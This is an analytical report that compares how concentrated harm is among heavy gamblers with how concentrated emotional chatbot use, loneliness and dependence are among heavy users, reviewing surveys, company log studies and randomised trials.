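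A Finnish population study had more mixed results. According to Browne and colleagues, people with milder control problems suffered most of the financial, emotional and work-related harms. But according to Volberg and colleagues, the most severe group accounted for more than half of the harms to health and relationships and of those involving illegal acts. In Massachusetts, the most severe group's largest share in any category was 37%, for illegal acts.

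### Mild harms and severe harms

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what belongs on the list of harms. *Opportunity Cost and Gambling* (Delfabbro, King and Georgiou, 2020) found that six of the ten items low-risk gamblers reported most often in the Victorian report were merely substitution. Any hobby that takes money and time, such as following a football team with a season ticket, leaves less for savings and other social events. The paper separates these items from clearer harms, such as worse performance at work, and proposes counting reduced savings only when the person rates it as at least a moderate problem clearly linked to gambling. It accepts that lighter gamblers can be harmed, and notes that some of them struggle to pay bills.

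Supporters of the longer list have some evidence that the mild harms on it matter. Browne and colleagues cite a survey of 1,742 people in Victoria in which those who reported any of five disputed harms had lower wellbeing and more distress. But people who report a mild harm are also more likely to report a severe one, which could explain part of the connection. Lower wellbeing among people who report only reduced savings would be more convincing evidence.

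Data from Japan show most clearly how severity changes the answer. In *National burden of gambling in Japan*, Hwang, So and colleagues (2024) asked 3,063 gamblers about the 72 items and weighted the results to represent 39 million. Problem gamblers were 1.5% of the total but had about 23% of all the harms. They averaged 9.1 harms each, about 20 times the average for everyone else. Their share of individual harms ranged from less than a tenth of cases to all of them.

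| Harm attributed to gambling in 2019 | People affected (estimate) | Share who were problem gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced savings | 3,339,000 | 10% |
| More smoking | 1,346,100 | 9% |
| Regrets about gambling | 805,900 | 22% |
| Distress about gambling | 419,500 | 42% |
| More credit card debt | 186,300 | 59% |
| Separation or end of a relationship | 79,100 | 72% |
| Loss of a major asset, such as a home | 55,400 | 92% |
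| Loss of a job | 47,700 | 100% |
| Attempted suicide | 19,900 | 91% |

For reduced savings, r is about 7.5. It could not have been very high, because 7.8% of the other gamblers also reported this harm. Even if every problem gambler in Japan had reported it, they would have made up only 16% of the cases. A yes/no question about a common, mild harm therefore cannot show that a small group bears most of it, which partly supports Delfabbro and King's complaint about scoring. For attempted suicide, r is about 670, ten times the value at which a group of this size would account for half the cases.

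The figures for severe harms rest on very few respondents. The survey had similar numbers of respondents with a PGSI score of 0 and with a score of 8 or more, but the first group represented 32.3 million gamblers and the second 574,000. On average, one answer from someone without gambling problems therefore counted as much as 56 from problem gamblers. The estimate for people without gambling problems is the same, 19,500, for eleven harms, from ending a relationship to needing emergency medical treatment, so a single respondent may account for many of these figures.

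A few answers like these can reverse the result for a rare harm. Problem gamblers made up only 28% of the people who attributed a bankruptcy to gambling and 13% of those who attributed violence to it. Most of the estimated cases came from people with a PGSI score of 0. Hwang and colleagues suggest that some of these harms resulted from gambling in earlier years, but careless answers could also explain some of them. If one in a thousand of the gamblers without problems ticked a box by mistake, that would add about 32,000 false cases, more than the total estimate for suicide attempts. The same difficulty may affect the serious harms that Browne and Rockloff found among lower-risk gamblers in Victoria.

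Other studies also find that problem gamblers' share of harm rises with its severity. Browne and colleagues report that problem gamblers accounted for about half of the harm in a New South Wales survey that asked about 21 moderate to severe harms. In Massachusetts, problem gamblers made up less than a third of the people with one, two or three harms but at least 90% of those with nine or more. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review by Raybould, Larkin and Tunney (2021), describes a study in which lower-risk gamblers reported almost no harm except to their finances and state of mind.

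### Where to draw the line around the tail

Whether the prevention paradox holds also depends on how many people belong to the high-risk group. The Massachusetts figures can be added up with three different cut-offs:

- five or more symptoms: 1.1% of the gamblers and 27% of the harms
- three or more: 3.2% of the gamblers and 48% of the harms
- at least one: 18% of the gamblers and 84% of the harms

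The paradox holds with the first cut-off, barely holds with the second and fails with the third, although the distribution of harm is the same each time. The harm is quite concentrated, and gamblers outside the worst 1% can still be far from typical, since the 82% without symptoms reported only 16% of the harm.

The threshold for counting someone as harmed matters as much. Browne and colleagues cite a study by Delfabbro and others of 554 gamblers in an online panel, in which each risk group's share of the harm varied greatly with that threshold. By 2021 Browne and colleagues had themselves concluded that choosing outcomes and thresholds selectively can produce almost any answer. They prefer to measure harm as a continuous loss of wellbeing, and say that most of the loss then falls on people with less severe problems. This method avoids arbitrary thresholds, but it again requires deciding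 how many mild harms equal a grave one.

The evidence suggests that most gambling harms, including some that are more than trivial, happen to people without severe gambling problems, although most of the gravest harms probably happen to people who have them. The claim that 85% of all harm falls on low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers is less certain, because it depends on how mild suffering is weighted against severe suffering.

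These studies also cover only about a year, which may make harm look more evenly spread than it is over a lifetime. Volberg and colleagues suspect that many people who report one or two harms cut back after a bad experience, while problem gamblers are harmed repeatedly. Consistent with this, ANU's *Harm profiles associated with low risk gambling* (2023) cites limited evidence that people are more likely to move into or out of the low-risk group than to stay in it. Another Massachusetts study that followed the same people over time found that most problem gamblers were relapsing rather than new cases. Over ten years, then, the mild harms would be spread across many more people, much as newcomers raised the top share of losses in British Columbia.

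Problem gamblers are not necessarily the heaviest losers. In the Japanese survey, their median loss for the year was 100,000 yen (about £700), ten times the median for gamblers with a PGSI score of 0, but 29% of them gambled less than once a week. The PGSI includes direct questions about harm, which an operator's accounts don't record, so ranking people by losses should identify harmed gamblers less accurately than ranking them by PGSI score. The 1.5% of Japanese gamblers who lost the most money therefore probably suffered less than 23% of the harms, the share that fell on problem gamblers.

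## How concentrated is emotional use of chatbots?

Emotional use of chatbots is probably quite concentrated, but no company appears to have published the heaviest users' share of it, a figure that is available for gambling losses. In recent surveys, between a tenth and a third of adults had turned to a chatbot for comfort or company, but only a few percent did so every day. A rough calculation from one British survey suggests that these daily users account for between half and four-fifths of days of emotional use. Use of companion apps seems about as concentrated, though the evidence is thinner.

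### How OpenAI and MIT measured it

Phang and colleagues used ChatGPT's own records for half of their study. They first wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each of which uses a language model to detect something in a conversation, such as ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or self-esteem issues. The other 20 look for narrower signs, such as the user seeking support or expressing affection, and run only if a related broad classifier flags the conversation. One instance is enough to flag a conversation, so long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake.

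Starting in late 2024, the researchers listed the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages each day in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who made the list once stayed in the study. The researchers compared these people with a random sample of voice users. The classifiers ran on more than 3 million conversations, and no human read any of them.

The main analysis covered the heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, about 6,000 people. For each classifier, the researchers ranked these users by the share of their conversations that triggered it. On most classifiers, the share for most users was at or near zero, often below 1%. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

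The classifiers seem to detect something real, since among roughly 400 people who had also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered them more often. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, trigger rates mostly held steady or fell over time, though they rose for a small group.

### Six thousand people out of 400 million

The long flat stretch of the line is more informative than the rise at the end, because a line sorted from lowest to highest always ends with the highest rates. Suppose nine-tenths of the heavy users triggered a classifier in 1% of their conversations and the last tenth in 25%. If everyone had the same number of conversations, the last tenth would account for 74% of those that triggered it. If the last tenth triggered it in an average of only 10% of their conversations, their share would be 53%. Either figure would support the researchers'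 conclusion that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of affective use, at least among heavy users.

The researchers published rates, but calculating the heaviest users' share of emotional use requires counts of emotional conversations or hours, because some people have many more conversations than others. Someone with two emotional conversations out of four has a rate of 50%, while someone with 20 out of 400 has a rate of only 5% but ten times as much emotional use. The researchers also sorted people separately for each classifier, so the last tenth for loneliness may be different people from the last tenth for pet names.

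The bigger problem is that the 6,000 were already extreme. About 400 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the group made up 0.0015% of users. Even if each had a thousand times as many emotional conversations as the average user, they would account for only about 1.5% of all such conversations. The top 10% of all users would be 40 million people, nearly all of whom were never close to qualifying for the daily list. Phang and colleagues published no top share or Gini coefficient for all users.

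The researchers acknowledge that they selected users on the assumption that heavy use and emotional use are strongly linked. Their data give this assumption some support, since heavy voice users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, in some cases more than twice as often. However, the 4,076 survey responses differed only slightly between the two groups. Heavy users were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

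Voice users may also be unusual. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones. But in a British survey reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), only 1% of weekly chatbot users mainly got spoken replies, while 87% mainly got text.

### Why 0.15% is not a top share

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is the source of the estimate, cited earlier, that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users in general show heightened emotional attachment. It put the share of messages at 0.03%. OpenAI looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence than to affective use. Someone who talks through a bad day with ChatGPT and then phones a friend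 should not count.

OpenAI's two percentages can't be combined into a measure of concentration. Suppose a million people send an average of 20 messages each in a week. By those percentages, 1,500 people would show attachment, in 6,000 of the 20 million messages, an average of four messages each. The percentages would be the same whether all 1,500 sent four such messages or 1,499 sent one each and the last person sent 4,501, three-quarters of the total.

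The 1,500 users may not be heavy users, and we can't tell from the share of messages that show attachment. That share is consistent with their averaging 20 messages a week, like everyone else, and showing attachment in a fifth of them, or averaging 200 and showing it in a fiftieth.

By definition, the 0.15% of users above the threshold account for all the messages showing attachment, because everyone below it counts as zero. Similarly, if a casino recorded only losses above £10,000, a tiny share of its customers would account for all recorded losses.

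The 0.15% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If the true rate were 0.05% and the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, OpenAI would estimate about 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people it counted would be false alarms. The company expects its estimates to change as its methods and users change, and warns that later figures may not be comparable.

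OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. At the October rate, about 1.35 million of them would show heightened attachment. That rate may have changed since October, partly because OpenAI has trained its models to encourage attached users to seek out other people.

### What surveys find

Surveys find far more emotional use than 0.15%. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues questioned 2,028 UK adults who were about to begin a month-long trial of AI conversation (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Rainie and Husser screened about 4,000 American adult internet users for Elon University (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). The American adult figures cited at the start come from Pew Research Center's *Americans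 and AI 2026* (2026). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people online (reported in Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

| Survey | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | The same, daily | 4% |
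| Gallup, reported by Gault | Ages 15–22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use chatbots weekly | Personal or emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults who use the internet | Any of seven uses in the past six months | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship, ever | 4% |

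This table leaves out a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association because it asked psychologists about their patients. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that more than three-quarters of over 1,200 psychologists had patients who discussed AI in therapy, and that some of these patients used it for support or friendship. A psychologist with 50 patients would be counted even if only one had discussed AI, so the survey doesn't show how common emotional use is.

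### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the gap between the surveys comes from their definitions. Rainie and Husser counted seven uses, including entertainment, and 66% of the people they classed as companion users had used AI for entertainment. Only 32% had discussed their feelings with it, 38% had asked for personal advice and 20% had turned to it when lonely. Companion users were 27% of online adults, so these shares equal about 9%, 10% and 5% of all online adults, close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

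Estimates of emotional use can also depend on how a question is worded. In Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University, 2026), 17% of companion users chose somewhat like a friend or confidante from three descriptions of their relationship with AI, but 31% of the same people said yes when asked directly whether AI was a friend. An unrelated 2025 paper with the same title found a wider gap among users of companion chatbots. In that study, 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using one, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "companion".

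The samples differ too. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 93% of participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. They recruited through a website for paid research, whose members are probably more comfortable online than most people. The 31% they found among weekly users is equivalent to 21% of their whole sample. Applying that 31% to the 35% of British adults who used chatbots weekly in the Ipsos study gives about 11% of adults. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the census, but people who sign up to talk to an AI for a month may already use AI more than others.

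Company logs give lower figures partly because they cover shorter periods and often count conversations instead of people. Suppose every user has 300 conversations a year, and for a third of users, ten of those are emotional. A survey about the past year would show emotional use among 33% of users, while a one-week log would show it among about 6%. Only 1.1% of all conversations would be emotional.

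Figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, fit this pattern. In 2025, Anthropic drew a random sample of about 4.5 million Claude conversations. BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship* reports that 2.9% were for emotional support or personal advice, broadly defined to include coaching, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. In 2026, Anthropic sampled another million conversations, and the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that about 6% sought personal guidance. This new category included advice on careers and money, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use doubled. Only 12% of the guidance conversations, or 0.7% of the whole sample, were about relationships. Like OpenAI's share of messages, these percentages don't show how the conversations were divided among users.

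OpenAI's estimate also has a much higher threshold than any of the surveys, since people can use a chatbot daily without showing exclusive attachment to it. In the Elon poll, 24% of companion users said they would miss AI a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. They make up about 6.5% of online adults, roughly 40 times OpenAI's rate, but people can miss AI a lot and still have a full social life.

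The logs and surveys differ enough in period, definition and threshold that they could reflect the same behaviour. Many people occasionally use chatbots emotionally, a few do so every day, and well under 1% show signs of an attachment that crowds out other things.

### General assistants

Kirk and colleagues' survey allows a rough estimate of how concentrated emotional use is. The survey mostly concerns general assistants, since 68% used systems such as ChatGPT and only 5% used AI designed for companionship. Of every 100 adults, four used AI emotionally every day, eight did so weekly and 21 did so less often. If weekly means once a week and the 21 less frequent users did so on six days a year, the four daily users account for 73% of all days of emotional use.

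The estimate depends on how we read the answers. The share falls to about 52% if "weekly" typically meant three days a week, and rises to about 80% if the eight weekly users include the four daily ones. Either way, the heaviest 12% of emotional users, who are 4% of adults, account for at least half of the days. Hours may be more concentrated than days, because days are capped at 365 a year and some people talk to a chatbot for much longer at a time than others.

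Children's use of generative AI apps can be very uneven. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, used a parental monitoring app's data on 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17. Of these, 2,072 had used a generative AI app. These users averaged 2.37 minutes a day on such apps, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The heaviest user averaged almost three hours a day, about 3.5% of the whole group's time on the apps.

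The researchers did not report the heaviest users' share of the time, but a minimum can be calculated from the quartiles. A quarter of users spent at most 0.04 minutes a day, the next quarter at most 0.18 and the third at most 0.84. If everyone in these three groups had spent the maximum, together they would have accounted for 11% of the time, so the top quarter accounted for at least 89%. This is nearly as concentrated as losses at British Columbia's online casino, where the top fifth of customers accounted for 90%.

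Most of this time was probably not spent on emotional conversations, though. ChatGPT was by far the most common app, and the records included uses such as homework as well as emotional ones. They also relied largely on keystrokes, so they would miss much of the time spent reading or talking.

Heavy use and emotional use are correlated. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from it. In the Elon poll, 44% of companion users who used AI daily had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 29% of those who used it a few times a week or month. But daily users were only 36% of the group, so they made up about half of the people who had discussed their feelings. Ranking people by how often they use a general assistant would leave many emotional users out of the heaviest users and include many programmers and office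 workers.

The few percent of adults who most often use general assistants for emotional support probably account for most of the days of such use. Most people who ever seek comfort from an assistant do so only occasionally.

### Companion apps

Many people who try a companion app soon give it up. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 20.2% had used one. Of those, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, and 7.6% (about 1.5% of all participants) used one daily. Among people who had tried any chatbot, only 7.7% had stopped at once or twice. In a May 2026 poll reported in Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of American adults had tried a companion app, including 10% who had used one just once and 8% who called themselves frequent users.

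We can also convert the British answers into days of use if we assume that "several times a week" means 13 days a month, "about once a week" means four, less frequent use means one, and people who tried an app once or twice no longer use it. The heaviest 12% of people who have ever used a companion app account for about half of the days. This is at the low end of the range for emotional use in Kirk and colleagues' survey, so by this measure companion app use is not clearly more concentrated than emotional use. Companion apps have fewer occasional users relative to regular ones.

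Session lengths suggest that hours of use are less evenly spread. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) surveyed users of companion chatbots, mostly Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Sessions typically lasted less than 15 minutes for 35.4% of respondents and 15 to 30 minutes for 42.6%. Only 1.28% reported sessions of more than four hours, which are over 16 times as long as those of less than 15 minutes.

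The closest figure to a share for the heaviest users comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that five of 114 donated chat histories contained 60.7% of the messages marked as showing reliance. But one or two people could change this figure a great deal in such a small sample, and someone who donated years of messages would count for far more than someone who donated a week's.

Neither Replika nor Character.AI appears to publish hours per user. Chats on Character.AI are extremely unevenly spread across its public chatbots. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) reports that the median character had nearly 400 chats, while the characters made by each of the ten most followed users had between 216 million and almost a billion. This doesn't show that use is concentrated in a few heavy users, because a few characters can be hugely popular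 even if everyone who talks to them does so equally often.

What people do with a chatbot may matter more than which kind of app they use. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), a second study drawing on the monitoring app, used a language model to sort by theme what 3,363 young people typed, and checked the results against human coding. The table counts a day once for each app a person used that day, and the last column gives the average number of days for each theme among people who had at least one.

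| Theme | Share of users | Share of days | Days per user with any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for a task or question | 83% | 62% | 9.4 |
| Friendly conversation | 25% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Support for sadness or anxiety | 12% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% | 7.1 |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% | 11.8 |

Many of the teenagers sought support from chatbots, but they did so on only about three days each, on average, over as much as nine months. Those who role-played did so much more often, and role-play was most typical of companion apps such as Character.AI and PolyBuzz. An average can hide a few very heavy users, and teenagers whose parents pay to monitor them are not typical of adults. Still, the pattern suggests that support-seeking is spread across many occasional users, while role-play depends more on people who return.

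The uses of companion apps and general assistants also overlap. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users mainly sought companionship and 13 of 15 ChatGPT users mainly used it to get things done, but some people in both groups moved between the two uses. Some of the most intense relationships are with general assistants. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that ChatGPT was the most common partner, at 36.7%, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. People who post in such a forum are self-selected, and ChatGPT has many more users than Replika. But because of that larger user base, ChatGPT could have more users in intense relationships than Replika does, even if such relationships are far rarer among its users.

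## Do the heaviest users suffer the most loneliness and dependence?

On average, people who spend more time with chatbots report more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Researchers have not shown that the extra time causes these problems, and nobody appears to have published what share of the problems occurs among the heaviest users. How the chatbot behaves, what people use it for and how they were doing beforehand seem to matter at least as much as how long they use it.

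### The 28-day trial

Much of the evidence about time spent using chatbots comes from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. These combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked).

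In every condition of the trial, people who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end, to socialise less and to show more signs of problematic use. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by time spent, the tenths that used ChatGPT most socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use.

The assigned conditions had less consistent effects. People who spoke with the chatbot were less lonely and dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but, if anything, less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so people can apparently become dependent on a chatbot without confiding in it.

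The researchers randomised the conditions, but participants chose how long to talk. Random assignment makes groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the condition. Heavy and light users weren't randomly assigned, so they may differ in other ways. For example, a participant who lost a job in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also finished the month lonelier, even if ChatGPT did nothing to make things worse. Adjusting for initial loneliness wouldn't account for the job loss, because it came later.

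The trial also included few people who would count as heavy users elsewhere. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. The heaviest user among the American children in the monitoring-app study averaged almost three hours. If harm jumps after an hour or two a day, this trial could not have detected it.

The trial also had no group that used no chatbot, so it cannot show whether a month of ChatGPT made people lonelier or less lonely overall. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships overall. But people who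 wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported more effect on their relationships. With only 183 participants, this trial could easily have missed a small average effect or a large effect on a few people.

### Does loneliness come first?

If lonely people turn to chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier even if chatbots are harmless. Researchers can investigate this by questioning the same people repeatedly to see whether changes in chatbot use or in loneliness come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) did this over 12 months with more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries.

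The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

These results can both be true. Someone can feel more alone without losing any friends, and a measure that changes slowly will show little change in a one-year study. However, Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, and researchers who try more than one measure are more likely to find a link by chance. The study was also observational, so other events could explain the order of the changes. For example, a divorce might lead someone to use a chatbot in spring and leave them isolated by autumn.

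*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit posts by 3,451 active Replika users from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. It compared the change in their writing with the change among similar Reddit users, including people who discussed ChatGPT or other general chatbots and people who never posted about AI assistants. Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to that of the comparison users. They also expressed more grief and wrote more about other people.

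This method removes constant differences between the groups, such as Replika users having always been lonelier. But a person's first post about Replika may come months after they started using it, or just after a bereavement that made them want a companion. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they have joined a community where others do. The method also compares users with non-users, so it doesn't show whether the heaviest users changed the most.

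### Randomising how warm the chatbot is

Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection by randomly varying the chatbot's behavior. They took an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a pattern in its internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this pattern, called a steering vector, made the model joke, express emotions and talk about itself as if it had lived a life, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. In simulated conversations, the setting held even when a user asked the model to behave differently, whereas written instructions often failed in that situation.

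In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

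On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. The gap shrank because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones.

Attachment grew over the same period. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warm ones, even as people felt less understood by the chatbot over time. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

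Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a study that paid £12 an hour. Losing the pay may explain some of the sadness, but it can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions, since both groups earned the same.

At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot rather than leave at once. Those who had talked with it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had a single conversation. Repeated conversations with a warm chatbot also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points, whereas a single session had no clear effect a month later. Attachment may therefore lead to heavier use, so when a study finds that heavy users are more dependent, the dependence could have caused the heavy use.

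Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found the warmest version overbearing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was equivalent to about +0.28, closer to the peak than to −0.5 or −1. The experiment varied the chatbot's warmth, but everyone talked for roughly the same time, so these results do not show whether a person who talks for three hours becomes more attached than one who talks for ten minutes.

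It does show that a chatbot's design can increase attachment even when the time spent using it stays the same. Limiting users to ten minutes a day would not remove this effect, which appeared at five to ten minutes.

### No average benefit, but possibly some hidden harm

The warm versions made people feel a little better immediately after a conversation, but this boost also faded. After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a very small average effect.

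The average effect could be near zero even if a few people were seriously harmed. About 800 people talked to a warm version. If eight of them had worsened by a full standard deviation and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. The trial is therefore better evidence against widespread harm to wellbeing than against harm concentrated in a few people.

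The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters finished 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than people who discussed politics. But those who discussed politics did better than people who had only one session, and those who discussed emotions did about the same as them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had from something else, without directly harming them. The comparison with people who had one session was between two separate trials, and nobody randomly assigned people to one trial or the other.

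Emotional conversations also increased reliance on the chatbot by almost 9 points, which seems to contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that personal conversations tended to lower dependence. But the two trials compared different things. Fang and colleagues compared personal conversations with open-ended ones, in which people could still bring up their problems. In the British trial, the reliance score partly measured whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or used its information, and people get more advice they can act on from a conversation about their career than from a debate about tax.

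### Did a few people carry the effect?

A 6-point average rise in sadness could mean 6 points for everyone or 60 points for one person in ten. To see how individuals differed, Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting were rising or falling over the month. They found four patterns:

- liking and sadness both rose: 45.2%
- liking fell but sadness rose: 23.0%
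- liking and sadness both fell: 18.1%
- liking rose but sadness fell: 13.8%

The researchers treat a drop in liking alongside a rise in sadness as a sign that dependency may be forming. They report one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.70, this implies that about 27% of the first group showed the pattern, compared with 18% of the second.

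So the pattern was fairly common even among people who debated politics with an unfriendly chatbot, and about two-thirds of the cases in the warm, emotional group would probably have occurred anyway. One reason may be that the classification uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 21 while their liking fell from 80 to 79 would be classified the same way as someone who could hardly bear to stop. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

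These results don't show whether the increase in attachment was concentrated. The pattern was too common to be limited to a very small group, but a few people with very large changes could still account for much of the average. Answering this would require knowing how the changes were distributed, such as what share of the total rise in sadness came from the top tenth of participants.

### Companionship and confiding on Character.AI

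Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. This is the study in which 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. They measured intensity of use with a scale originally written for Facebook, which covers how often people use the chatbots and how much the chatbots are part of their daily routine.

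More intense users had higher wellbeing overall. Users who mainly sought companionship had lower wellbeing than others, and Zhang and colleagues report that this gap was larger among more intense users and among those who disclosed more about themselves. The table shows, for each group, the change in wellbeing associated with an increase of one standard deviation in intensity or disclosure, which we calculated by adding the coefficients in their models.

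| Main reason for using Character.AI | More intense use | More self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Anything else | +0.30 | +0.08 |

Among people who mainly wanted companionship, intense users were no worse off than light users. The wellbeing gap between companionship users and people who came for other reasons, such as entertainment, grew with intensity because wellbeing was higher among intense users who came for those other reasons. However, companionship users who confided more reported lower wellbeing.

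These figures are uncertain, partly because only about 133 people gave companionship as their main reason. When the researchers instead identified companionship users from how they described their chatbot, or from the chats that 237 people donated, the gap did not change significantly with intensity. The positive link between intensity and wellbeing also needs some caution, because the intensity scale partly measures how proud people are of using chatbots, and cheerful people may be prouder of their hobbies.

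The survey took place at one time, so it can't show whether confiding in a chatbot lowers wellbeing or unhappy people have more to confide. The donated chats make the second explanation plausible, since 60.8% of the high-disclosure conversations were about emotional distress. The data don't fully support the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but the lower wellbeing of companionship users was about the same whether they had many close contacts or few.

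The number of close contacts did affect the link between intensity and wellbeing. By the same kind of calculation, one standard deviation more intensity went with wellbeing 0.36 points higher among people with small social networks, but only 0.14 points higher among people with large ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. A more hopeful explanation fits the numbers equally well: isolated people get more out of using chatbots intensively. Either way, the numbers don't support the idea that intense use goes with the lowest wellbeing among isolated people in particular.

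### Are hours the right measure?

Two people can each spend an hour a day with a chatbot, one in a single conversation before bed and the other asking 20 quick questions because she no longer trusts her own judgement. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* that feeling dependent was more closely related to how often people turned to a chatbot than to how long they stayed.

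In a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, 74 said they felt dependent on them. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the others typically used them several times a week and reported only a small increase. The two groups did not clearly differ in how long their sessions lasted or how long ago they had first used a chatbot.

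Changes in a person's use over time can reveal people whom a ranking by hours would miss. Someone who has gone from two minutes a day to 20 may be developing a habit, but will rank below a programmer who has used a chatbot for three hours a day since starting a job.

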